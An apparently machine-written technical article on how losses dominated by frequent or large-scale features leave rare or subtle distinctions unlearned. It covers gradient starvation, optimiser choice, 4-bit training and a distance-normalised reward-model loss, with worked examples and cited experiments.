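# How training losses dominated by easy variance leave subtle distinctions unlearned

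## What it means for easy variance to dominate a loss

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its loss. The loss measures how far the model's predictions are from the correct answers, usually averaged over all the training examples. A model can have a low average loss if it handles the frequent, large or obvious cases well, even if it gets a few important cases wrong. Easy variance is the part of what a model must predict that simple, frequent or large-scale features account for. A subtle distinction is a difference that matters to the designer but is rare in the data, small in scale, or both.

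Take the target $y = 3a + 0.3b$, where $a$ and $b$ are independent inputs, each with mean zero and variance 1. The variance of $y$ is $9 + 0.09 = 9.09$. A model that has found $a$ and ignores $b$ predicts $3a$ and is off by $0.3b$, so its average squared error is 0.09. Practitioners often report such a result as variance explained, which is 0 for a model that always predicts the mean and 1 for a perfect one:

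$$1 - \frac{\text{average squared error}}{\text{variance of } y} = 1 - \frac{0.09}{9.09} \approx 0.99$$

The model explains 99% of the variance in $y$ without learning $b$, one of the two things it had to learn. Noise in real targets makes this gap even harder to notice. With noise of variance 1 added to $y$, the model that ignores $b$ explains 89.2% of the variance, while the best possible model explains 90.1%.

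Whether the omission matters depends on the task. If the model has to rank items and the inputs are normally distributed, $3a$ puts about 97% of random pairs in the right order. But it gives the same score to any two items with the same $a$, and those may be the pairs the designer wanted it to tell apart.

Squared error is the standard loss for predicting quantities. In an example from Google's *Linear regression*, a model predicts 23.1 miles per gallon for a 2,370-pound car that gets 24, so the squared error is $0.9^2 = 0.81$. Squaring enlarges errors above 1 and shrinks those below it, which is why $b$, with a tenth of $a$'s coefficient, contributes only a hundredth as much variance. The usual loss for predicting labels is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it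 is 0.5, and 4.6 when the model makes a confident mistake and gives the correct label only 0.01.

Training lowers either loss by following its gradient, the list of slopes that shows how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. If the model above is written as $\hat{y} = w_a a + w_b b$ and both weights start at zero, the loss is $(3 - w_a)^2 + (0.3 - w_b)^2$, with initial slopes of $-6$ in $w_a$ and $-0.6$ in $w_b$. The first training step therefore moves $w_a$ ten times as far as $w_b$. But $w_a$ also has ten times as far to go, so in this simple case both weights approach their targets at the same relative rate, and a long enough run learns to use $b$. The arithmetic shows how a model can score well while missing a feature, but whether training actually leaves the feature unlearned depends on how fast the model learns different features, how much capacity it has, how noisy the data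 are and when the run stops.

### Four conditions that people run together

Rarity is the most familiar case. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the example of a century of daily yes-or-no predictions for something that happened on 25 days. A model that always predicts no misses every event but is still right on 36,499 of the 36,524 days, an accuracy of 99.93%.

The same case looks slightly different under cross-entropy. If the model assigns every day the true base rate of about 0.07%, its average loss is 0.0057, far lower than if it predicted 50% every day. Yet the 25 event days supply about 88% of that loss, although they are less than a tenth of a percent of the data. Because events are so rare, anyone who reads only the average loss will miss the model's failure to predict them, but the loss may still contain a signal that training could use.

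Some evidence suggests that rarity alone does not always prevent a distinction from being learned. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained activation probes, which are small predictors that take a language model's internal activations as input, to recognise spam from one to ten spam emails. They measured AUROC, the chance that a random spam email scores above a random ordinary one, where guessing gives 0.5. Among the five best probes, training against 1,750 ordinary emails gave an AUROC 0.045 higher on average than training on equal numbers of each. The task was easier than it might have been because spam is a simple concept for a modern language model, as Tyagi and Heimersheim point out, and because several of the probes used a loss that gave the rare class extra weight.

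A distinction can also be present in every example but have only a small effect on the target, as $b$ does. For example, tyre pressure might shift a car's mileage by half a mile per gallon in a fleet that ranges from 8 to 50. Ignoring tyre pressure would then add 0.25 per car to a model's squared error, and collecting data on more cars wouldn't change that per-car amount.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, compare rare features and weak ones on a single scale. In their linear model, which learns a mixture of regression tasks, a feature's usefulness for lowering the loss is the frequency of its task times the variance the feature accounts for, and the best model with room for $N$ features keeps the $N$ most useful. By that measure $0.3b$, with variance 0.09 in every example, is as useful as a feature as strong as $3a$ that appears in one example in a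 hundred. In practice, collecting more examples that contain the feature can help only with the rare one, because $b$ is already in every example.

Other distinctions have inputs that barely differ. Suppose two answers to a programming question are identical except that a loop in one runs a step too far, which makes that answer useless. The effect on the target is as large as it can be, and such pairs may be common. However, inside a language model the two texts become nearly the same vector of numbers, so any simple score computed from that vector is nearly the same for both. The failure does show up in the loss, since a model that cannot separate the pair has a loss of 0.69 on it, the same as guessing by coin toss. But the pair produces only a weak gradient for the parameters.

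The last condition is an easier feature that predicts the same labels. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) called the resulting loss of training signal "gradient starvation", and *Gradient Starvation* (2020) takes its title from that term. One thought experiment imagines a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move on every board. A network trained on the book can learn chess or just learn to read the arrows, and *Gradient Starvation* notes that both solutions bring the training loss to zero. Failing to learn chess therefore doesn't raise the loss at all, whereas the omission in the tyre-pressure case raises it slightly. More pages from the same book would not help, because every board would still have an arrow.

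A network can rely on an easier feature even when it predicts the label less accurately than a harder one. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen built inputs with one feature that a single linear layer can extract and another that requires a parity computation, which no linear layer can perform. The harder feature matched the label 90% of the time, but their five-layer networks still relied more on the easy feature when it matched only 80% of the time. The easy feature's dominance of the loss does not fully explain this result, since using the harder feature would have given a lower loss.

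Real data sets mix these conditions. In one experiment in *Gradient Starvation*, a network sorted photographs of celebrities by hair colour, blond or dark. Blond men made up less than 1% of the training images, and being male predicted dark hair. The network did well on average, but its accuracy on blond men was 40.35%. That figure alone can't separate the effect of rarity from the effect of the misleading cue.

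### Four systems where the problem matters

A reward model scores how good a response is, and developers use its scores to train language models to give better answers. It learns from pairs of responses in which a person or an AI preferred one. The usual training loss is the Bradley-Terry loss, which is the negative log-probability that the preferred response scores higher. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) contrasts easy pairs with subtle ones. An easy pair might be a refusal of a harmful request and an answer that complies, while a subtle pair might be a correct program and a near-copy with a logical error.

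An oversight classifier flags harmful, deceptive or otherwise unwanted inputs, outputs or internal states. Many are activation probes, which began as a diagnostic technique and are now used as safety monitors (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). They easily distinguish openly harmful requests from everyday ones, but have much more trouble distinguishing a request to deploy malware from a request to analyse it during an authorised investigation. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on the easy kind of broad data and 0.701 to 0.860 on matched pairs about the same topic.

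Interpretability researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to reconstruct a language model's activations from a few features in a large learned dictionary. The loss typically combines squared error with a penalty for using many features at once. Frequent features supply the easy variance, and the subtle distinctions lie in the rare ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial activations generated from 3,200 known features of widely varying frequency. Three of the designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent.

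A value probe reads a model's activations and predicts expected reward, success or preference strength. On reasoning tasks, it usually predicts the chance that an attempt will end in a correct answer. The easy part of that prediction is the question's difficulty, and the subtle part is how this particular attempt is going. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, warn that a probe fitted directly to the final reward can rely on fixed properties of the question. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, rebuilt a published kind of early-prediction probe and got an AUROC of 0.849 across problems but 0.496 between attempts at the same problem, which share the same $a$.

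A critic makes the same kind of prediction during reinforcement learning, where its estimates help decide which steps of an answer deserve credit. In one case from *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a single false claim in a trigonometry solution cut the estimated chance of success by 0.992, but the critic predicted a rise of 0.036.

### Late or never, and what might help

A model may learn a subtle distinction late or never. If it is only late, longer training or more data may be enough. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, the outcome depended on model size. Small models failed on rare tasks that they had the capacity to learn, and training them up to ten times longer did not improve the loss, while wider models learned those tasks. The researchers saw the same pattern when they planted artificial tasks in the pretraining data of language models with between 4 million and 4 billion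 parameters.

Learning also doesn't always progress steadily. *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning* (2026) followed networks on regression problems that had a dominant rule and some exceptions. On several problems, the networks partly learned the exceptions, then went back to applying the rule to them, and finally relearned them. Someone who stopped training in the middle would have concluded that the exceptions were unlearnable. Rarer exceptions made the dip in performance deeper, but one problem showed no dip at all, so the structure of the rule matters too.

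A model that seems not to have learned a distinction may have learned it without using it. Shah and colleagues (2020) devised a test in which each image joins a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, and either half is enough to predict the label. Every network they trained ignored the photograph. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same data, treats a network's top-ranked components as its most important features, and finds that networks generally pick up the photograph half. If that is right, "unlearned" is too strong a word for at least some of these failures.

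The other question is whether changing the loss, the target or the order of the data helps. In the running example, once a model predicts $3a$, the examples with the largest errors are those where $b$ is far from zero, so a loss that gives badly predicted examples more weight puts more emphasis on learning $b$. Focal loss is the best-known version for classifiers. Changing the target means subtracting $3a$ and training on the residual, $0.3b$. A model that ignores $b$ then explains none of the variance instead of 99% of it. Changing the order of the data could mean showing the model, at some stage of training, only examples with nearly the same $a$, so that $b$ accounts for almost all the remaining differences in the target.

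All of this is simple when someone already knows what $a$ is and the data contain no noise. With noise, the worst-predicted examples may just be mislabeled. Theory also offers limited guidance, at least on data order. According to *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026), there is still no general account of why curricula (schedules that select or order training examples by difficulty) work when they do, and their benefits for neural networks are typically modest and depend on the setting.

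## How gradient descent divides learning between easy and subtle features

Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with vanishingly small steps, makes it easiest to see why both weights in the running example, $y = 3a + 0.3b$, approach their targets at the same relative rate. Here, time $t$ is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, which sets the size of each step.

### Learning speed in a linear model

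Take a linear model whose inputs are independent and have mean zero. Input $i$ has variance $\sigma_i^2$, current weight $w_i$ and correct weight $w_i^*$. Apart from noise, half the average squared error is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \sigma_i^2\,(w_i^* - w_i)^2,$$

and gradient flow moves each weight at the rate $dw_i/dt = \sigma_i^2 (w_i^* - w_i)$. If the weights start at zero, the error that remains at time $t$ is

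$$w_i^* - w_i(t) = w_i^*\, e^{-\sigma_i^2 t}.$$

The input's variance sets the speed of learning. The size of the correct weight doesn't appear in the exponent, so a small effect on the target does not slow learning here. Both $a$ and $b$ have variance 1, so after 5 units of time both errors have fallen to $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%, of their initial values.

Rare features are learned more slowly. Add an input $c$ that is +1 or -1, equally often, on 1% of examples and 0 on the rest, so that its variance is 0.01. When the errors on $a$ and $b$ have fallen to 0.7%, the error on $c$ is still $e^{-0.05}$, about 95%. Reducing it to 0.7% takes 500 units of time, a hundred times as long, however much $c$ matters on the examples where it appears. An input that is present in every example but barely varies is also learned slowly, because its variance is low too. This slows learning from preference pairs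 whose two responses have nearly identical representations inside the model.

The common feature $a$ limits how much a higher learning rate can speed up learning of the rare feature $c$. With discrete steps of size $\alpha$, each step multiplies a weight's error by $1 - \alpha\sigma_i^2$. At $\alpha = 1$, the model fits $a$ in one step, while the error on $c$ falls by only 1%. Above $\alpha = 2$, the error on $a$ grows with every step and training diverges.

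### Why weak effects come late in deeper networks

Effect size starts to matter once the network has a second layer. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) shows how this happens in networks without nonlinearities. A two-layer network of this kind can represent only functions that a single layer could, but it learns differently because the gradient for a weight in one layer depends on the weights in the other layer.

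The simplest case is one path per feature, with a weight $u$ into a hidden unit and a weight $v$ out of it. The path's overall effect is $p = uv$, and the correct effect is $s$. If the input has variance 1 and the two weights start out equal, gradient flow on half the squared error gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p\,(s - p).$$

While $p$ is near zero it grows in proportion to itself, so almost nothing happens at first. Then growth speeds up, and it levels off near $s$. The time needed to get from a small starting value $p_0$ to half of $s$ is

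$$t_{1/2} = \frac{1}{2s}\,\ln\frac{s - p_0}{p_0},$$

which, apart from the logarithm, is inversely proportional to $s$.

Suppose the network has two outputs, one for $3a$ and one for $0.3b$, and both products start at 0.001. The network learns half of the strong effect by $t = 1.3$ and half of the weak one by $t = 9.5$, which takes about seven times as long. This ratio approaches ten as the starting weights shrink. When the network has learned 99% of the strong effect, it has learned about 1% of the weak one.

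This example depends on having two outputs. Saxe and colleagues state their result for modes, the independent patterns that link inputs to outputs, and a single output $3a + 0.3b$ has only one mode, which combines $a$ and $b$. A fully connected two-layer linear network that starts with very small weights would learn both at once. A weak effect is learned late when it has its own mode, which a small coefficient alone doesn't guarantee.

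### Gradient starvation

Fitting $a$ does not change the average gradient for an independent $b$ under squared error, but it does under cross-entropy. In a two-class task, let $m$ be the margin, the score in favour of the correct label. The probability of the correct label is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-m})$, and the loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$, whose derivative with respect to $m$ is $-(1 - p)$. The gradient for every feature in an example is therefore multiplied by $1 - p$, whichever feature made the model confident.

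Suppose every example contains two cues that point to the correct label, one of size 3 and one of size 0.3, and a linear classifier starts with both weights at zero. The weights grow in a ratio of 10 to 1, so the cues' contributions to the margin grow in a ratio of 100 to 1. The classifier reaches 99% confidence after about 11 units of time. With only the weak cue, it would take about 1,140 units. With both cues present, the weak cue's own contribution would take more than $10^{200}$ units to reach that level, because the margin grows only logarithmically once the strong cue has made the classifier confident. The gradient never becomes exactly zero, so the weak cue's contribution would eventually reach that level, but no training run could last long enough.

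*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* proves that, for a classifier with one hidden layer, the time to reach a given accuracy on a class is inversely proportional to the class's share of the data and to the length of its input vectors. If all vectors have the same length, a class that makes up 1% of the data takes about 99 times as long to learn as a class that makes up the other 99%. The proof assumes that a straight line through the origin separates the classes, that the hidden units are already divided between them when training starts, and, in the basic version, that all examples of a class are the same vector. These are strong assumptions, and the paper acknowledges that they bypass much of what happens in deep learning.

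The later *Gradient Starvation* demonstrates the effect with a network of 500 hidden units trained to separate two interlocking crescents of points in a plane, a dataset known as two moons. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After the points were shifted slightly, so that a straight line could separate the crescents by a narrow gap, the network used only the horizontal coordinate and reached a negligible loss with a boundary very close to the points. Longer training did not restore the curved boundary, nor did weight decay (a penalty on large weights), dropout, batch normalisation, a different architecture or a different optimiser.

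The paper's theorem covers a narrower case. It concerns a two-class task and a network so wide that its output is practically linear in its parameters, with two features that partly share examples. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the features' strengths, with $s_1 > s_2$, and $z_2^*$ is the trained network's response to the weaker one, then

$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0.$$

Making the strong feature stronger reduces what the network ends up learning about the weak one. Because the loss in the proof includes weight decay, this result describes where training ends rather than how long training takes. The two-cue example has no weight decay, so its weights have no finite end point.

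*Gradient Starvation* also proposes a remedy, spectral decoupling, which replaces the penalty on weights with a penalty on large outputs. This limits how far the strong feature can raise confidence. One experiment used coloured digits whose colour agreed with the label 80 to 90% of the time in the training data but only 10% of the time in the test data. Ordinary training scored 23.7% on the test data and spectral decoupling scored 68.4%, where label noise capped any method at 75%. The network trained with spectral decoupling learned the digits' shapes as well as their colour. In the celebrity photographs, accuracy on blond men more than doubled, to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell by three points. The tuning was generous in both experiments, since the digit experiment used the test data to choose its settings and the phot、graph experiment needed four tuned parameters.

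Starvation isn't always harmful. If the strong feature remains reliable after deployment, ignoring the weaker ones may protect the network against overfitting, as the same paper conjectures.

### When a delay becomes a loss

Features that are learned slowly most often go unlearned because training stops too soon. If the correct weight of $c$ is 1, ignoring $c$ adds only 0.005 to a loss that started above 4.5. The slow improvement that remains looks like a flat curve, so someone watching it could reasonably end the run. Standard schedules also lower the learning rate to zero at a fixed step, whether or not the model has learned the rare features.

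A network with too little capacity never learns the subtler features, however long it trains. Saxe and colleagues find that a two-layer linear network with fewer hidden units than there are modes learns only the strongest modes. Nonlinear networks may reach a limit sooner than their number of units suggests, since Huang and colleagues' small models failed on rare tasks that they had enough capacity to learn.

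Regularisation has a similar effect. Adding a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda w_i^2$ to the linear model's loss moves the final weight to

$$w_i = w_i^*\,\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_i^2 + \lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, the weight on $a$ ends at 99% of its correct value and the weight on $c$ at 50%. In the two-layer path, the same kind of penalty on $u$ and $v$ subtracts $\lambda$ from the effect, or removes it if $s \le \lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.3$, 90% of the strong effect remains and none of the weak one.

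Gradient noise is harder to analyse. Each training step estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, and rounding in the hardware adds further error. If this noise averages to zero, it should cancel out over many steps, but a feature that appears only a few times in the whole run provides few gradient estimates to average.

### Rare facts in low-precision pretraining

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, tested this by varying numerical precision. Developers can make training cheaper by multiplying matrices of 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, and they usually judge the result by validation loss, the loss on text held out from training. Lu and Zhang trained small language models from scratch on invented biographies, each with six facts such as a birth city and an employer. They divided the people into nine equal groups, whose biographies appeared 1, 2, 4 and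 so on up to 256 times. They measured how many more exposures a model needed to recall a fact when trained with emulated 4-bit arithmetic in Nvidia's NVFP4 format.

Trained on biographies alone, the 4-bit model needed 1.32 times as many exposures (95% interval 1.16 to 1.50), although its validation loss was only 0.5% higher. When the biographies were scattered through web text, it needed 1.52 times as many (1.35 to 1.71), and its loss was 2% higher. Some of the difference in exposures comes from 4-bit rounding during the recall test. When both models were tested in 16-bit arithmetic, the ratios fell to 1.26 and 1.30.

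The loss hides most of this because it weights each fact by its frequency. In the biographies-only data, half the tokens (words or word pieces) that state facts belong to people seen 256 times, whose facts both models know. The 4-bit model's cross-entropy on all fact-stating tokens was 0.32 higher than the other model's when every fact counted equally, but only 0.04 higher when facts were weighted by frequency.

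To find the cause, Lu and Zhang applied 4-bit rounding only to the backward pass, the part of the computation that produces the gradients. Validation loss rose by just 0.1%, but the model needed 13% more exposures. In otherwise normal 16-bit training, adding random noise that averaged exactly zero and had the same size and pattern as the rounding error had a similar effect, increasing the exposures needed by 11%.

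The noise acts through Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, which divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the typical size of that parameter's gradients. Noise inflates this estimate, which shrinks the steps. In an experiment with twice the error of the 4-bit format, this shrinking behaved like a lower learning rate, and the harm it caused faded as training went on. Noise also replaces some of the signal in the update. The harm from this did not fade and made up about two thirds of the total, with an uncertainty range of 38 to 91%. Raising the learning rate to restore the average step size did not recover the lost learning.

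The 4-bit model learned common facts later but did not catch up on rare ones. By the end of the biographies-only run, its recall was within one percentage point of the other model's on facts seen 32 times or more. It was still 11 to 12 points behind on facts seen two to four times, and the data contained no more exposures to them. Switching to 16-bit arithmetic for the last fifth of training did not improve recall of rare facts that had appeared only before the switch. An adaptation of Nvidia's published training recipe closed 60% of the loss gap but only 42% of the exposure gap, so a team that tuned its recipe by validation loss would overestimate how much of the exposure gap it had closed.

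The models had fewer than 100 million parameters and saw at most a billion tokens, so the size of the effect in a production model is unknown. The comparison at equal validation loss is also less certain than the main one. The estimated penalty is about 1.2 times, but on web text the interval for some measures of recall is consistent with no penalty.

### Do easy tokens starve hard ones?

Supervised fine-tuning trains a language model to reproduce example answers token by token, and most of those tokens are routine. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (Shen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) argues that the easy tokens use up the "optimization budget" before the model can learn the rare tokens on which correct reasoning depends. The paper calls this gradient starvation and expresses it as an inequality in which the expected gradient is much larger from an easy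 token than from a hard one.

Cross-entropy produces a smaller gradient on the correct token's score when the model already predicts that token well. The gradient has size $1 - p$, where $p is the probability the model assigns to the correct token. It is 0.01 when $p = 0.99$ and 0.9 when $p = 0.1$, which is ninety times as large. The gradient on the parameters also depends on how strongly they affect the score at that position, which could narrow or widen this gap. But the loss itself gives no reason to expect larger gradients from easy tokens than from hard ones.

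Easy tokens can outweigh a hard one only when their gradients add up. If 99 of every 100 tokens are easy and have probability 0.99, and all of them push the parameters in the same direction, their combined pull is 0.99, against 0.9 from the hard token. If they push in unrelated directions, their combined pull is about 0.1. It also falls to about 0.1 if they all push in the same direction but training has raised their probability to 0.999. The claim by Shen and colleagues is therefore most plausible early in fine-tuning, when thousands of tokens push toward the same new format or tone. After that, the dominance shrinks on its own unless the run ends first. A hard token also differs from the starved feature in the two-moons data in that no other feature has predicted it correctly, so its loss stays high and its gradient stays large.

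Large gradients are not a reliable sign of learning. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, used reinforcement learning to train three language models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on several tasks at once, drawing equally from each. In a mix of four subjects, the squared gradient for programming was up to 15 times that for mathematics, yet programming's reward improved among the least. In a mix of three mathematics sets, basic arithmetic had squared gradients up to 33 times those of the others, but it improved least after the halfway point.

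Wu and colleagues then sampled tasks in proportion to the size of their gradients. Average accuracy fell in five of six comparisons, in the worst case from 69.67% to 66.00%, although it should have risen if large gradients marked the tasks with the most to gain. They conclude that large-gradient tasks bias training at the expense of the rest. Their data support the claim that gradients are imbalanced better than the claim that the imbalance is harmful, because they did not test a method that equalises the gradients, and some small-gradient tasks improved more than the dominant one. The result also concerns reinforcement learning, where gradient size follows different rules than it does under cross-entropy on fixed answers.

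### Optimisers and learning rates

The hundredfold delay for $c$ assumed plain gradient descent, in which every weight shares one step size. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple model to show why that assumption matters. Suppose class $k$ makes up a fraction $\pi_k$ of the data and has its own weight, with a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}w_k^2$. After $t$ steps of gradient descent, the weight is $(1 - \alpha\pi_k)^t$ times its starting value, so the weight for a rare class barely changes. Sign descent, a simplified version of Adam, uses only the sign of each gradient, which removes the factor $\pi_k$, so the weights for rare and common classes change at the same speed.

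The same pattern appeared when they trained GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on Wikipedia text. Gradient descent made little or no progress on rare words, while Adam made progress on words of every frequency. To test whether frequency was the cause, they added about 10,000 new classes of five images each to a standard set of handwritten digits, which has ten classes of about 5,000 images each. The rare classes then made up half the data, and only gradient descent stalled on that half. The experiment used the full data set at every step, which rules out small batches as the cause. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss also helped gradient descent, which is consistent with frequency being the cause.

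Language differs from the century of daily predictions because rare words, though individually negligible, together account for much of any text, so failing on them noticeably raises the average loss. Kunstner and colleagues don't claim that imbalance fully explains Adam's advantage. Imbalance also doesn't always slow gradient descent. When the inputs are nearly orthogonal, meaning they share almost no components, gradient descent fits rare and common classes equally fast.

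Adam adjusts each parameter separately, which works best when a rare feature has its own parameters, such as the output weights for a rare word. Adam has a harder time separating features that share parameters. Muon, a newer optimiser, works on whole weight matrices. It splits a matrix's gradient into independent directions by singular value decomposition, $G = USV^\top$, and discards their sizes, $S$, so the update $UV^\top$ moves equally far in every direction. A direction produced by a few rare facts then gets as large an update as one produced by thousands of common facts.

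Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, tested whether Muon helps with rare knowledge. In a model of 160 million parameters, validation loss after 10,000 steps was 3.92 with Adam and 3.57 with Muon. Earlier research locates stored facts in the feed-forward layers and the attention weights that carry content. Using Muon on only those weights gave a loss of 3.59, nearly the whole gain, while using it on only the attention weights that determine which tokens the model attends to gave 3.89. On a separate knowledge task with a few common classes and many rare ones, both optimisers did well on the common classes and Muon did better on the rare ones.

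Wang and colleagues also prove, for a one-layer linear memory, that Muon learns common and rare facts evenly however the model represents them, whereas Adam's errors can be very uneven for some representations. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) proves that Muon scales better than gradient descent on this kind of task, and *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (2026) finds it particularly effective when the frequencies of facts follow a heavy-tailed power law. All three proofs concern simplified memories, not full language models. No one yet knows whether Muon would reduce the extra exposures that 4-bit training requires, because Lu and Zhang tested only a variant of Adam. Natural-gradient methods, which researchers have tried on sparse autoencoders, also aim to make learning more even, but do so differently.

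A better optimiser may help less with gradient starvation than with rarity. Sign descent would help a lot in the two-cue example, because it would raise both weights at the same speed. The weak cue would then supply 1/11 of the margin instead of 1/101, and its weight would keep growing steadily. But switching to Adam did not restore the curved boundary in the two-moons experiment, perhaps because the vertical coordinate has no weight of its own there.

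The learning rate can also matter if some examples contradict the easy feature. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on data in which a simple cue, such as a digit's colour, usually but not always matched the label. Networks learn the cue first at any learning rate. A large rate then makes their outputs grow quickly, and they misclassify the exceptions with high confidence.

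Those confident mistakes can dominate the loss. In a two-class task where 2.5% of examples contradict the cue, a network that follows the cue with a margin of 1 gets about 10% of its loss from those examples. At a margin of 5, the share is 95%, and most of the gradient pushes the network away from the cue. In the experiments, networks did better on balanced test data when the exceptions' share of the training loss had reached a higher peak. Large learning rates matched or beat the alternatives that Barsbey and colleagues tried, including focal loss, when judged jointly on robustness, compressibility and use of the right features.

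A larger learning rate helps only until training becomes unstable, and only when the data contains exceptions to the easy feature. A network that relies on the arrows in the chess book is never wrong, so a larger learning rate has no mistakes to amplify.

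## Reward models: obvious differences outweigh fine ones

A reward model usually consists of a language model, which turns a prompt and a response into a vector $h$, and a score layer, which computes the score $r = q \cdot h + c$ from learned weights $q$ and a constant $c$. If $r_+$ is the score of the preferred response in a training pair and $r_-$ that of the rejected one, the Bradley-Terry loss on the pair is

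$$L = -\ln p, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}, \qquad m = r_+ - r_-.$$

This loss is the cross-entropy from the two-cue example, with the score difference as the margin $m$, so an obvious difference between two responses can cause gradient starvation for a finer one. This doesn't happen in pairs that differ only in fine ways, because no obvious feature predicts their labels, but their gradients are small for another reason.

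### Prediction error times distance

The constant $c$ cancels in the margin, which leaves $m = q \cdot (h_+ - h_-)$. The gradient for the score layer is therefore

$$\nabla_q L = -(1 - p)\,(h_+ - h_-),$$

and its size is $(1-p)$ times $\lVert h_+ - h_- \rVert$. The first factor is the prediction error, which is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly. The second is the representation distance, which depends on how different the two texts are inside the language model, whether or not the difference matters to anyone.

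Suppose the model misranks two pairs equally badly, with $m = -1$, and their distances are 10 and 1. The prediction error is 0.73 for both, so the updates have sizes 7.3 and 0.73. The distant pair's margin moves 100 times as far as the close pair's, because the distance enters again when the new weights multiply $h_+ - h_-$. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step on each pair moves the distant pair's margin from $-1$ to $-0.27$ and the close pair's from $-1$ to $-0.993$.

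The imbalance shrinks as the model learns the distant pairs. At a margin of 5, a pair at distance 10 has a prediction error of 0.0067 and an update of 0.067, while a close pair still at a margin of zero has an update of 0.5. The imbalance is therefore most harmful early in training, or when the distant pairs carry contradictory labels that keep their margins small. Early training matters a lot because reward models are often trained on each pair only once.

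All of this is exact for the score layer, which has a few thousand of the model's billions of parameters. For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues derive only an upper bound. If $J_+$ and $J_-$ describe how each response's vector changes when the network's parameters change, the gradient there has size

$$(1-p)\,\lVert (J_+ - J_-)^\top q \rVert \;\le\; (1-p)\,K\,\lVert q \rVert\,\lVert h_+ - h_- \rVert$$

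for some constant $K$. The bound limits how much a close pair can change the network, but it doesn't guarantee that a distant pair will change it a lot. It also assumes that responses with similar vectors react similarly to changes in the parameters, which could fail if two texts reach nearly the same vector by different routes.

The approximation holds up fairly well in practice. In the Gemma-2B model, the distance between the final vectors correlated at 0.93 with the corresponding quantity for the whole network. In Llama-3.2-3B, the correlation was 0.68 at the start of training and later rose to 0.93.

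### Which pairs get weak updates

Xie and colleagues measured gradients on RewardBench, a benchmark that sorts preference pairs into Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, gradients grew steadily with the distance between the two responses. Reasoning pairs had the smallest gradients on average and also the smallest distances, while Safety and Chat pairs had much larger distances.

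One of their Reasoning examples asks for a program that finds the largest prime factor of a number $n$ that is not prime. The correct answer goes through the divisors of $n$ and checks whether each one is prime. The rejected answer is the same program with one letter changed, so that it checks whether $n$ is prime instead. That check always fails, so the program returns 1 for every input. The reward model trained with the ordinary loss preferred the broken program.

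These measurements come from benchmark pairs, not training data, so they show which kinds of pairs tend to get weak updates but not how common those pairs are in a typical training run.

### NormBT

Xie and colleagues propose a corrected loss, NormBT, which multiplies each pair's loss by

$$\frac{\mu}{\lVert h_+ - h_- \rVert},$$

where $\mu$ is a running mean of the distances. After each batch, the new $\mu$ is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the batch's mean distance. If $\mu = 5$, the two pairs in the example get weights of 0.5 and 5, and both produce a score-layer update of size 3.7. The correction is only partial, since an update of equal size still moves the distant pair's margin ten times as far, though no longer a hundred times. Focal variants of the Bradley-Terry loss alter the other factor, the prediction error.

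The experiments used Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-3B with two datasets of 80,000 pairs each. Unified-Feedback combines data from many open datasets, and the Skywork preference data is curated for quality. Xie and colleagues tuned the learning rate of the ordinary loss extensively, which makes the comparison fairer. The table gives RewardBench accuracy in percent, first with the ordinary loss and then with NormBT.

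| Base model and data | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, Unified-Feedback | 95.3 → 95.8 | 40.4 → 39.8 | 78.0 → 78.0 | 75.4 → 80.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Unified-Feedback | 95.5 → 96.9 | 49.9 → 49.8 | 81.7 → 84.2 | 71.7 → 76.9 |
| Gemma-2B, Skywork | 81.3 → 83.8 | 73.4 → 73.5 | 82.4 → 82.5 | 77.5 → 80.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork | 86.0 → 83.8 | 78.3 → 78.7 | 89.9 → 88.8 | 67.1 → 74.6 |

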